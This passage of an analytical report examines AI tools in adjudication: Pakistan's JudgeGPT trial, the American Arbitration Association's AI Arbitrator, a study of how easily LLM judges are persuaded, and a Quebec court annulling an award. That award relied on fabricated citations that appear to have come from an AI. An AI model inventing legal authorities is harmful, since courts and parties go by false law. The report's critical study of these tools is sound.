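A tool's design can make checking faster. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students complaints to analyse. AI highlighting of passages reduced the time by 30% without any measured loss of quality, while a one-sentence AI summary made no difference. They also describe an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues, in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints. Each review took an average of 148 seconds without highlighting and 83 seconds with highlighting of the words that had most influenced the summary.

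A research tool could save time in the same way by opening each judgment at the passage the tool relied on. But the two employees also said that highlighting made them trust the summaries more. And a highlighted passage would not have helped with *Arturo D.* if the sentence overruling that case was on another page.

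## JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

JudgeGPT is a chatbot for judges in Pakistan's trial courts. Its developers tested it in a field experiment with 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary. These judges had access to it while deciding real disputes, unlike the law students who tried Vincent AI and Gemini. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) estimates that JudgeGPT helped courts resolve more cases and finds little sign that judgments got worse. It also analyses what the judges typed into the chatbot, which is unusually direct evidence of how much of their judging they delegate to a language model.

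Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. At the end of 2024 its courts had 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in the trial courts. The average judge in the experiment decided about 115 cases a month. Higher courts' rulings bind trial judges or carry great weight with them, so trial judges routinely have to find precedents.

### How JudgeGPT finds its sources

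JudgeGPT combines a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with retrieval-augmented generation over a collection of 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. Most of the opinions come from easylaw.ai, a database that Pakistani judges often use when drafting judgments. The developers split every document into passages of about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, with a short overlap between neighbouring passages.

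When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT turns it into search terms and ranks the passages using BM25, a standard keyword method. A passage scores higher if it contains more of the search terms, and rare words count for more than common ones. The program adds the ten highest-ranked passages to the judge's question, and the model writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources. The program also gives the model a hidden instruction to cite only cases it has been given, but language models do not always follow instructions.

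Unlike keyword matching, HYPO orders precedents by the legally relevant features they share with the current case. Suppose a judge deciding the shop dispute searches for spills and warning signs. A judgment that mentions signs repeatedly because the shop had none may rank above one about a shop that did have a sign. BM25 also takes no account of who won, so all ten passages could favour the customer. HYPO would look for the best precedents for each side, but only among the 33 cases coded for it.

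Judges can use the footnotes to check an answer, but ten passages come to about 7,500 words, which would take around half an hour to read. A judge who decides five cases a day cannot do that for every question. A passage may also omit the case's outcome or a later paragraph that limits the rule.

### Five groups of judges

Every judge in the experiment took a course of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. Most learned how to use JudgeGPT, which tasks suit it, and how to check its answers against the sources. The others took a general course on technology and law.

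| Judges | JudgeGPT? | Course | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | March–April 2024 |
| 492 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | September–October 2024 |
| 218 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | February–April 2025 |
| 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February–April 2025 |
| 182 | No | Technology and law | February–April 2025 |

1,197 judges had the tool and the targeted training, 180 had the tool and the general course, and 182 had only the general course. The judges came from 118 courts.

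Judges with the targeted training used JudgeGPT much more. Forty weeks after getting access, they had logged in nearly 60 times on average and entered more than 200 prompts. Judges who had taken the general course had logged in about 20 times and entered fewer than 50 prompts.

Training may not explain the whole gap, because the 1,559 judges were not all randomly assigned among the three conditions. According to the researchers' design document from October 2024, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges registered early and could be assigned only to an earlier or a later course on JudgeGPT. Only the 580 who registered afterwards could be assigned to any of the three conditions. The early group may have been keener, since they already used online legal resources more and rated their own research skills at about 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.2 in the later group.

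The paper's appendix reports a fairer comparison, using only the 580 later judges, for a survey question about how often judges used AI at work. Compared with having no access, targeted training raised the share of frequent users by about 8 percentage points, and the general course with JudgeGPT raised it by about 7. Neither increase was statistically significant. The appendix does not report the same comparison for logins.

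Judges without JudgeGPT could still use other chatbots, and about 55% of them said in the survey that they used AI frequently. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges were already using.

### Where the 1,848 cases come from

Pakistan publishes the number of cases resolved in each district every year, but not the number each judge resolves. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated what share of each district's judges had received JudgeGPT and the targeted training in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases in 2024 than in 2021–2023, compared with the change in other districts. In simplified form, the model is:

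cases resolved = β × (share of judges treated) × (1 in 2024, otherwise 0) + district effect + year effect + controls

The district effect accounts for permanent differences between districts, and the year effect for changes that affected all of them. The controls include the number of judges and vacancies. The estimate of β is 9,239, which is how many more cases a district would resolve each year if all its judges had been treated. In the median district about 20% of judges were treated, so the predicted gain is 9,239 × 0.20 = 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the 29,201 cases the average district resolves annually.

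The early registrants who got the tool first were chosen at random, but the number of judges who registered in each district was not random. Districts with many keen judges might have improved anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between districts beforehand, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A further 492 judges received JudgeGPT in September 2024, so judges in some comparison districts were also using it by the end of the year.

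The estimate also implies a large effect on each judge. With 20 judges in an average district, 9,239 more cases per year is about 462 more per judge, an increase of a third. Over 40 weeks, that is about 355 more cases per judge from a little more than 200 prompts, well over one case per prompt. A judge could reuse one improved template in many cases, or apply what she learned in the course without opening the chatbot. Even so, it is hard to see how such light use could have had so large an effect.

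Nationwide growth in case closures may be another explanation. Pakistan's courts closed 3.3 million cases in 2023 and 4.96 million in 2024, a rise of 50%. The year effect subtracts the same number of cases from every district, although large districts would normally contribute much more to such a rise than small ones. If large districts also had higher treatment values, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT could include growth that had other causes.

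That possibility matters because the summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for the "share" of treated judges. A share cannot exceed 1, and 48 looks more like a number of judges, which would tend to be higher in a large district. The mistake may be confined to that table. An alternative calculation that uses the number of treated judges and controls separately for court size also shows a gain, but the estimate is much less precise. The evidence therefore favours some increase in resolved cases, but the figure of 1,848 is uncertain.

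The estimate also does not separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. The judges who took the general course started in 2025, after the court data end, so the estimate compares judges who had both JudgeGPT and the course with judges who had neither. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without training. That may be true of gains in how much judges used the tool, but the trial did not measure how many cases untrained users resolved.

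The researchers also estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for each dollar spent on running it, assuming that eight judges with the tool could do the work of ten without it. They acknowledge that no court reduced its staff, and the calculation leaves out the labour of building and maintaining the system.

### Appeals and the quality of judgments

Judges who resolve more cases might be taking less care. Judges with JudgeGPT did not report working longer hours, so if they resolved a third more cases, they spent about a quarter less time on each. They could have saved some of that time by drafting faster and some by checking less.

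Appeals did not increase. The average district had about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and the model predicts about 0.17 fewer where a fifth of the judges were treated, a fall of less than 1% that is only marginally significant. The figures cover appeals to other judges within the district courts, not to the High Courts, and it may take years before researchers can count how many decisions higher courts reverse. An appeal also depends on a party noticing a mistake and being able to afford a challenge.

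The researchers used a language model to assess the quality of writing in roughly 4,000 opinions. It compared pairs of opinions by the same judge, one from before the course and one from after, on clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion better 42% of the time in the control group and about 59% of the time among judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training. The difference was only marginally significant, and in a joint test of both groups with access, the researchers could not rule out that the tool had no effect.

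To check this measure, two experienced Pakistani lawyers each compared the same 90 pairs without knowing which opinion came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with each other 73.0% of the time, and the model agreed with them 70.6% of the time. When both lawyers preferred the same opinion, the model agreed in 75.9% of cases. Random choices would agree about half the time, so the model's preferences are a somewhat informative but very noisy measure of quality. The lawyers compared the texts without checking whether the judge had decided correctly, so they could have preferred a clear, well-organised opinion that relied on a misdescribed precedent.

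The choice of opinions is another weakness. Ash and Mehmood (2024) preregistered the trial as *Courts of Tomorrow* and planned to use a random sample from the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. Instead, the researchers collected opinions that judges submitted with their coursework, and judges may have chosen ones they were proud of. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that it was not feasible for legal experts to evaluate large numbers of judgments.

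The appendix and tables are less reassuring. Judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training cited about three fewer statutes and precedents per opinion than the control group's average of 7.4. That difference was not significant by itself, but a joint test of the two groups with access was. A second analysis, which counts citations on a very different scale, found no effect. If citations did fall, judges may have cut unnecessary references or done less of their own research.

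AI-detection software classed 15% of the control group's text as AI-generated. The estimated share was about 9 percentage points higher with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 28 points higher with JudgeGPT and the general course. The 28-point estimate is very imprecise, so this is only weak evidence that judges with targeted training let the model write less of the final text.

### What judges asked for

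The chat logs show what judges wanted from the tool. A language model sorted their conversations by task, and the appendix gives the average shares for 805 judges:

| Task | Share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| General legal questions | 39.7% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 16.7% |
| Writing new text | 15.2% |
| Finding statutes or cases | 11.8% |
| Help deciding a particular case | 7.8% |
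| Summarising or answering questions about a document | 4.2% |
| Translation, critique and other uses | 4.6% |

The most common task is asking general legal questions, which the training warned against because the model is more likely to invent an answer when a question is not tied to a particular law or precedent.

The same model also sorted conversations by what the judge seemed to want from the AI. In more than half, the judge sought information. In about 17%, the judge appeared to have made all the decisions and wanted the chatbot to carry out a task, such as correcting grammar. Another 18% were classed as "Substantive AI Delegation", in which the judge supplied facts or a document and left the chatbot to choose the outcome, produce the reasoning or write the opinion.

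One judge asked whether a man was entitled to bail after an investigating officer had added his name to a smuggling case. Another described two brothers in a dispute over their late father's business. One brother said their father had owned it. The other claimed to have set it up himself and said their father had owned only the land. The judge asked, "what should be the fate of case?" The answer depends largely on which brother to believe, and the chatbot had heard neither of them.

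JudgeGPT recorded 135,021 conversations between March 2024 and May 2026. If 18% of them involved delegation, about 24,000 did. Some of these were probably not about real disputes, because the registered plan was to record lectures and homework as well as everyday work. A judge may also ask for a suggested outcome just to compare it with her own view, and this would count as delegation in the logs even if she had already made up her mind.

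The categories can also understate how much judges delegate to the chatbot. The instructions to the classifying model include "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." as an example of a task in which the judge has done all the intellectual work. But that request gives no reasons for the acquittal, so the chatbot would have to supply them, and the judge would not test her decision by writing the reasons herself. The paper reports that people checked the quality measure, but does not report that they checked these labels.

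### Did training reduce delegation?

Compared with judges who had JudgeGPT and the general course, those with targeted training used a larger share of their conversations to improve and summarise text and a smaller share for general legal questions, as the course had recommended. Mehmood and colleagues also report that training encouraged judges to decide first and then ask the AI to put the decision into words. They don't state in their discussion how much, if at all, the share of delegation fell. Most of the trained judges were early registrants, so some of these differences may reflect who signed up.

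Even if trained judges delegated in a smaller share of their prompts, they could have delegated more often overall, because they used the tool so much more. Suppose untrained judges delegated in 10 of 50 prompts (20%) and trained judges in 20 of 200 (10%). Training would then have made the average prompt safer but doubled the number of times a judge let the chatbot do the judging.

Use also declined. In March 2025, 692 people logged in at least once, but in May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 account holders did. The researchers do not report whether the remaining users kept the habits they had learned, or whether the others had moved to newer chatbots, which have better models but do not come with a course on how judges should use them.

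### Nobody tested whether judges catch mistakes

The trial counted requests, resolved cases and appeals, but did not test whether judges accept wrong answers. The researchers did not plant errors in JudgeGPT's replies or report how often judges opened the footnotes. The model that classified the conversations received only the judges' prompts, so its classifications could not show whether an answer was right or whether the judge relied on it.

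The original plan could have produced some of this evidence. Ash and Mehmood intended to record the chatbot's answers and match them with the text of each judge's rulings, to learn when and how judges used them. The 2026 paper contains no such comparison. If the answers are still available, researchers could look for false or misused citations and count how many appeared in judgments. In a stronger test, researchers would give judges the same case file and a chatbot answer that misdescribes one precedent, then compare how many trained and untrained judges notice the error.

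The prominent Pakistani barrister Salahuddin Ahmed warns in Geo News' *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments* (2026) that using AI could lead judges to wrong decisions. His warning is not evidence of how often judges who use JudgeGPT make such mistakes.

Pakistani judges have the formal power to reject anything a chatbot suggests. The Supreme Court held in March 2025 that AI must support judges and not replace them, according to a summary by the policy institute IPRI (2025). National guidelines followed in April 2026, and ARY News' *AI to be used in Pakistani courts* (2026) reports that they leave judges' authority over verdicts unchanged. Meaningful control also requires judges to reject wrong answers in practice, and the trial provides no evidence of how often they do.

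JudgeGPT's evaluators had a stake in its success. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built it with the Federal Judicial Academy, and Ash taught the courses. They declare no competing financial interests and registered the trial in advance, though they listed the number of resolved cases only as a secondary outcome. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, who according to the Daily Times wrote the Supreme Court's decision, had supported JudgeGPT's development, and the researchers thank him in the paper. A test of whether judges notice the chatbot's errors would be more convincing if someone else ran it, though these ties don't make the results wrong.

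## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The AI Arbitrator drafts the decision in every case, unlike JudgeGPT, which drafts a judgment only when a judge asks for one. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, launched the service on 3 November 2025, according to its press release *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool that a major arbitration institution has deployed to generate awards.

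### From claim to signed award

Suppose a roofer says that the owner of a warehouse still owes him $40,000. The owner wants to deduct $10,000 because the roofer finished 20 days late and the contract sets a penalty of $500 a day. The roofer replies that the owner emailed him to wait for some skylights. The contract, however, excuses a delay only if the roofer gives written notice of it, and the two disagree about whether their emails count. (The dispute is invented.)

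The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out most of the procedure. Its web page on the service, *AI Arbitrator*, and a feature in The Verge by Feiner (2026), *All rise for JudgeGPT*, describe what happens on screen. (Feiner's title does not refer to the Pakistani chatbot.)

1. Both parties agree to use the service. If the owner refuses, the roofer gets his fee back, and a contract that requires arbitration with the association sends them to its ordinary procedure.
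2. The parties file written arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round. There are no witnesses, and neither the program nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions.
3. The program, which runs on OpenAI's models, summarises the claims, exhibits and law. It also produces a timeline and a list of the key issues. The parties can correct the summaries or comment on them.
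4. The program picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. She has to disclose anything that might cast doubt on her impartiality, and a party can object to her.
5. The arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments, and confirms or edits each key issue. The program then generates a legal analysis of each issue, and she can give feedback on it.
6. The program drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and the division of costs.
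7. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before she signs. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments.

The parties can catch some mistakes. If the summary leaves out the email about the skylights, the roofer can point that out. But he never sees the legal analysis or the draft award, so if the program wrongly concludes that the email does not count as notice, only the arbitrator can correct the error. Parties don't normally see a human arbitrator's draft either, but in an ordinary case the person who wrote the reasoning has also read the file. After the award is issued, the parties have ten business days to request corrections, and they can do so only for clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

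### Training, price and savings

The association developed the program with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. They trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, then refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing.

Past cases therefore influence the draft in a way that is hard to challenge. HYPO prints the precedents it relies on, so a lawyer can read one and distinguish it. Arbitration awards are generally confidential, so the roofer has never seen the 1,500 awards and cannot distinguish them. Omer Er, a New York lawyer, warns in an interview with Mealey's International Arbitration Report that such a collection preserves the biases of past arbitrators and may work against legal arguments that none of them had considered.

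A claim costs $2,500 to file, and a counterclaim costs another $2,500. That is cheap for a $40,000 dispute, but the fee has to cover the association's administration and the human arbitrator's pay. The rules do not specify how the money is divided. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, the entire $2,500 would pay for just over six hours of an arbitrator's time.

The association puts the savings at 35–45% of the cost and 20–25% of the time, without explaining on the same page how it calculated these figures. It now describes them as early results from the AI Arbitrator, but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same numbers in October 2025, before the service opened, and attributed them to "early testing".

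The association's projection in days is more ambitious. Feiner reports that such cases usually take 60 to 75 days and that the association expected the new service to take 30 to 45, a cut of more than 40% if the midpoints are compared. But if both parties used all the time the rules allow, a case would last at least 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the comment stage, so the association seems to have assumed that the parties would file early.

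The service began with two-party construction disputes, and in May 2026 the National Law Review still described it as limited to them. Mondaq had reported plans to add other industries and larger claims that year, but the association's page on the service refers only to construction cases. The page, the rules and the association's articles about the service do not give the number of cases decided or how often arbitrators change the draft. The second figure would be the most useful for judging whether the arbitrator or the AI controls the outcome.

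### The Resolution Simulator

In March 2026 the association announced a second product, the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding forecast of how an arbitrator might decide a documents-only construction dispute. It uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator, according to the American Arbitration Association (2026). No human arbitrator issues the result. A lawyer might use it before filing a claim or when deciding what settlement to accept.

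The user supplies the arguments for both sides, so the forecast can be only as balanced as that material, although the association's page for the *Resolution Simulator* describes the tool as neutral by design. The roofer may not know that the owner has kept a record of days when nobody came to work. Even if he knows all the facts, he may argue the owner's case less well than the owner's lawyer would.

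A party could also use the simulator to rehearse for an actual arbitration. Mondaq's *Could AI Decide Your Next Dispute?* advises practitioners to try it and to organise their submissions so that an AI can read them easily. Clear headings are unobjectionable, but a lawyer could go further and test ten versions of the same argument to see which one wins. This would help only if the wording of an argument can change the outcome.

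### Can better advocacy change the draft?

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, tested language models for something close to this. They used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the judges had disagreed. Four language models of differing quality acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty model configurations acted as judges. Some were the same model with more or less reasoning, and some of the models also served as advocates. Each judge decided 1,200 disputes between randomly chosen arguments from two different advocates.

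Because every advocate was equally likely to be on either side, a judge that paid no attention to the quality of the advocacy should have sided with each about half the time. For two advocates who met n times and won m₁ and m₂ of those disputes, the measure of persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

If one advocate won 70 of 100 disputes, p would be 40 ÷ 200, or 0.2, the amount by which its success rate exceeds one half.

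All 20 judges favoured the stronger advocates, who typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. In each judge's most unequal pairing, the better advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. GPT-5.1 was among the less persuadable models and ruled for the stronger advocate about 60% to 62% of the time on average.

Part of the experiment tested whether the stronger advocates had found better legal points or had expressed the same points better. In half the trials, every advocate received a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have narrowed the gap between weak and strong advocates if legal content had made the difference. But averaged over the 20 judges, p fell only from 0.137 to 0.131, so the models seem to have responded largely to presentation.

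A low score is not always a good sign, because a judge should be open to persuasion. A model that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one would also score low, and Suttle and Lillis think this inability may explain some of their results. They chose cases in which either answer was defensible, so an advocate's skill would probably matter less in a simple dispute about an unpaid invoice. They did not test the AI Arbitrator, and nobody has run the same experiment on human judges, who may be just as easy to sway.

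The possibility still matters for this service because the association hopes to attract small businesses and people without lawyers. If the warehouse owner has a good lawyer and the roofer writes his own statement, the draft may favour the owner for that reason. An arbitrator who reads the submissions first might notice that the lawyer has made a weak point sound strong. She may be less likely to notice if she first reads a draft that already treats the point as sound.

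### "Let the AI lead"

The American Arbitration Association says the award belongs to the human arbitrator. In its *Faster. Better. Smarter*, published the day after the launch, technology chief Diana Didia compares the program to a "very muscular co-pilot" and says of the arbitrators, "It's their award." *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, from June 2026, calls the human role central.

Suttle (2026) gives a different account in *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland's Gazette. He quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the whole concept is "to let the AI lead" and that the human's role is to review and validate the output. Suttle gives neither a name nor a source for the remark, and its original context has not been found. The job title suggests that he means Didia, but the words do not appear in *Faster. Better. Smarter* or in her later interview on the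 same subject.

That interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, supports the substance of the remark. It explains that tools for summarising documents do not influence the arbitrator's judgment, while the AI Arbitrator is meant to, by proposing outcomes that arbitrators must validate. The argument for this is that people get tired, have biases and run out of time, whereas a program can read every line. The association has also used similar words itself, describing the future of arbitration as "AI-led and human-guided" on a page for its video series, *AI Arbitrator: The Human Element* (2026).

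The rules also have "AI Led" in their title, and parties who accept them consent to have the program make "a preliminary decision". This is consistent with "It's their award", because an arbitrator can be fully responsible for an award that the program proposed, even after contributing almost nothing to its reasoning.

How much the human arbitrator contributes depends on how she reviews the draft. In March 2026, Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticised the association for publishing no firm guidance on how deeply the human must examine the submissions and the award. The association does say it trains arbitrators to review AI-generated analyses.

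A losing party would struggle to learn what happened in a particular case. Under the rules, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. They can request documents from the platform, except those the association considers privileged or confidential, and the rules do not specify whether that excludes the draft. This could matter if the roofer asked a court to annul the award because the arbitrator had delegated her decision. A Quebec court annulled another award for that reason in 2026.

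### Reviewing a draft or deciding first

An arbitrator who decides the roofing dispute from the file has to answer the question about notice herself. She reads the contract and the emails, leans one way, and tries to write reasons. When she reviews an AI draft, the question already has an answer, and she has to check whether anything is wrong with it. Er describes this as a shift from deciding afresh to assessing machine-produced reasoning.

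The two tasks can lead to different results even if the draft contains no false statements. Suppose the draft allows the $10,000 deduction because the contract requires written notice and the roofer never sent any. An arbitrator who checks each sentence against the file will find support for all of it. But nothing in the draft prompts her to ask whether an owner who told the roofer to wait can penalise him for waiting, as she might have done if she had started with the emails.

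Another problem with numbers is anchoring, the tendency for a person's estimate to stay close to a figure she has already seen. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) asked 167 American federal magistrate judges how much they would award a seriously injured man. Some first had to rule on a hopeless request to dismiss the case for being worth less than the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the request.

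Even an obviously random figure can have this effect. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals throw loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who threw a nine gave an average sentence of about eight months, compared with about five months for those who threw a three.

The program derives the figure in a draft award from the evidence, not at random, so an arbitrator should take it seriously. But she risks staying close to it when it is wrong. Neither experiment tested arbitrators or reasoned drafts. The nearest evidence on AI advice is a Spanish experiment by Agudo and colleagues. When the advice was wrong, people did better if they judged the case before seeing it.

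Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, told Feiner that he would welcome AI that outlines the issues or summarises long transcripts. But he thinks asking it to draft an opinion when the judge is undecided comes too close to "letting the AI get to the answer first", because the judge may then play down the evidence against that answer.

The association's procedure partly addresses this concern. The arbitrator can change the list of issues before the program analyses them, and comment on the analysis before it drafts the award. If she adds the owner's email as a separate issue in step five, the draft should address it. But by then the summaries have shaped her understanding of the dispute, and the rules do not require her to record her own answer, or even to read the original submissions, before she sees the program's analysis.

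The platform could easily add such a requirement by hiding each analysis until the arbitrator had entered a provisional answer and a sentence of reasons. This step would take some of the time the service is supposed to save, and in the Spanish experiment most of the benefit was lost once people saw the advice. But it would leave a record of what she thought before the program influenced her.

That record would also help test the association's view, reported by Feiner, that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI Arbitrator's decision as with another human's. The article gives no rate of disagreement and does not explain how the association reached this view. If arbitrators had read the program's decision before they were asked about it, anchoring could have made them more likely to agree.

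If we accept the claim, though, it gives a standard for judging the missing figure on revised drafts. Suppose two arbitrators who separately decide the same 100 roofing disputes reach different results in 20. Arbitrators who review the program's drafts with the same independence should then change the result in roughly 20 of 100. If they changed it in only two, they would probably be deferring to the draft. The association could check this by comparing its drafts with the signed awards and having a second arbitrator decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the draft.

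## A Quebec award annulled for delegation, and the rules on AI in arbitration and courts

On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because he found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026). Parties who use the AI Arbitrator agree in advance that a program will draft the award, but the parties to this dispute, which concerned payments to a care residence in Montreal, had not. Few courts anywhere have ruled on whether an arbitrator may delegate authority to AI.

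### A claim almost three years late

Centre de Santé Osman houses adults in care for a public health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. The two signed agreements in August 2019, but Osman did not receive its first resident until 23 months later. Osman asked the authority for about C$1.2 million for the period in between. The authority refused in August 2021 and confirmed on 3 November that its refusal was final.

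A national agreement between the health ministry and Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, governs such disputes. It gives a residence 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement, unless the authority and the association agree in writing to extend the deadline. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024. The parties then chose an arbitrator from a list of ten names. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

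ARIHQ and Osman gave the court two reasons to annul the award. The first was that Quebec's Civil Code does not let parties replace the legal time limit for suing, here three years, with their own. Sheehan rejected this. A court cannot annul an award because the arbitrator misread the law. The result itself must conflict with fundamental principles, and this one did not. The Court of Appeal had already upheld a clause that required a contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days. Such a clause sets a condition for acquiring the right to sue and does not shorten the time for suing.

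The arbitrator could have cited that decision. He relied on these references instead:

| Reference in the award | What the arbitrator cited it for | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| A 2016 article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand | Forfeiture (losing a right by missing a deadline) rests on freedom of contract | Untraceable |
| *City of Montreal v. Syndicat des cols bleus*, 2005 | A collective agreement can set a forfeiture deadline | No such decision; the number belongs to another case |
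| *Groleau v. Yellow Pages*, 2011 | Contractual forfeiture is lawful | No such decision; the number belongs to another case |
| *Tremblay v. Commission scolaire de la Jonquière*, 2002 | A forfeiture clause is not a legal time limit for suing | No such decision; the number belongs to another case |
| *CHU Ste-Justine* arbitration, 2018 | An arbitrator accepted a 30-day deadline in a contract | No such award; a real case with a similar number concerns a 30-day deadline in a statute |

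The arbitrator relied only on these authorities in his own reasoning, and the others appeared in his summary of the parties' positions. According to a commentary on Mondaq, neither party had argued the authorities he relied on, so neither had a chance to look them up before he issued the award.

The invented cases also seem to have led him to put the 90-day deadline in the wrong legal category. Sheehan considered it settled that only legislation can create a forfeiture period, so the deadline could not be one. The real decision on the 120-day clause would have supported the same result on a different ground.

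### From false citations to delegation

ARIHQ and Osman's second argument was that the false references showed AI had drafted the award. The health authority replied that Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but the code lets a court annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the applicable procedure. He held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person.

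He gave two further reasons for barring delegation. First, writing reasons is part of deciding. He quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that people who judge often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Second, arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, so they may not discuss a pending decision with outsiders. An arbitrator may still use clerks, research assistants and translators, or consult colleagues, as long as she remains responsible for the drafting.

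The authority also argued that the court should not conclude that the arbitrator had used AI without expert evidence. Sheehan answered that a civil claim needs proof only on the balance of probabilities, and that anyone could see that the case numbers led to unrelated decisions. The authority's examples concerned Chinook, a spreadsheet tool for Canadian immigration officers, but in those cases the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. Because every source cited in the award was fictitious, Sheehan found it more likely than not that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and had given up reviewing the result.

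That inference goes beyond the evidence. Five false references are strong evidence that a language model produced at least part of the award and that nobody checked it, but they do not show who decided that the claim was late. The arbitrator could have decided this at the hearing and then asked a program to justify his conclusion. But if writing reasons is part of deciding, as Sheehan held, an arbitrator who lets a program supply the whole legal basis has delegated part of the decision even if he chose the result himself. This argument would be much weaker if the program had supplied only one footnote.

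### When a breach is serious enough

A breach of procedure does not automatically void an award in Quebec. The court must weigh the nature of the breach in the context of the arbitration, whether it undermined the integrity of the process, and how much it affected the award. Sheehan found the breach significant and likely to damage the parties' trust in the result and in arbitration generally. The false cases were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably believe that the arbitrator would have reconsidered if he had checked them, so the breach had probably affected the outcome.

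He added that not every award with false references, or with help from AI in the drafting, should be annulled. A court might uphold one if the arbitrator made minimal use of AI or used it on a less important issue. The result might also differ in an appeal or a judicial review, where a court can examine the decision itself and may uphold it if it is correct or reasonable. In an annulment case, the court may not review the merits. That rule normally protects awards, but here it meant the court could not uphold the award by finding that the arbitrator had reached the right answer.

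Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. There is no sign of an appeal. Osman gets a second hearing, though the new arbitrator may dismiss the claim again, this time citing the real decision. The health authority must argue the point again because of a mistake it had no part in.

### Proving delegation when every citation is real

Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how to detect excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as fabricated citations. If the program had found the decision on the 120-day clause and described it accurately, the award would have looked sound. ARIHQ would have had no evidence of delegation to show the court, even if the arbitrator had signed the draft without reading it. As more tools search real judgments before they answer, fabricated citations will become a less useful sign of delegation.

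A party might instead have to rely on the timing of the award and the arbitrator's remarks, as John LaPaglia did in an American case after losing an arbitration against the video game company Valve. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the winter holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and had wanted to finish before a trip.

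The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the rest of his evidence. The award contained statements that LaPaglia said were not in the record, including one about the gaming platform Roblox and one about a partnership between Sony and Microsoft. His lawyer's law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the style suggested AI.

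ChatGPT's answer is very weak evidence, because people also write awkward and repetitive paragraphs. The timing is also weak evidence, since a diligent arbitrator can write two pages a day. The facts from outside the record are more troubling, but the arbitrator might have already known them or found them in an ordinary web search. They would be a problem no matter who wrote the paragraph, because the parties had no chance to respond to them.

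Valve pointed out that LaPaglia's own petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it. The words seem to come from an annotation printed with the case.

In December 2025 the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) without deciding any of this. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* explains that the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring it to federal court on other grounds.

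The best evidence of delegation would be the arbitrator's chat history and successive drafts, from which a court could see whether she gave the program her conclusion or asked it for one. But the secrecy of deliberations, which Sheehan gave as a reason for the bar on delegation, also makes these records hard for the losing party to obtain.

### Tribunal secretaries and the Yukos awards

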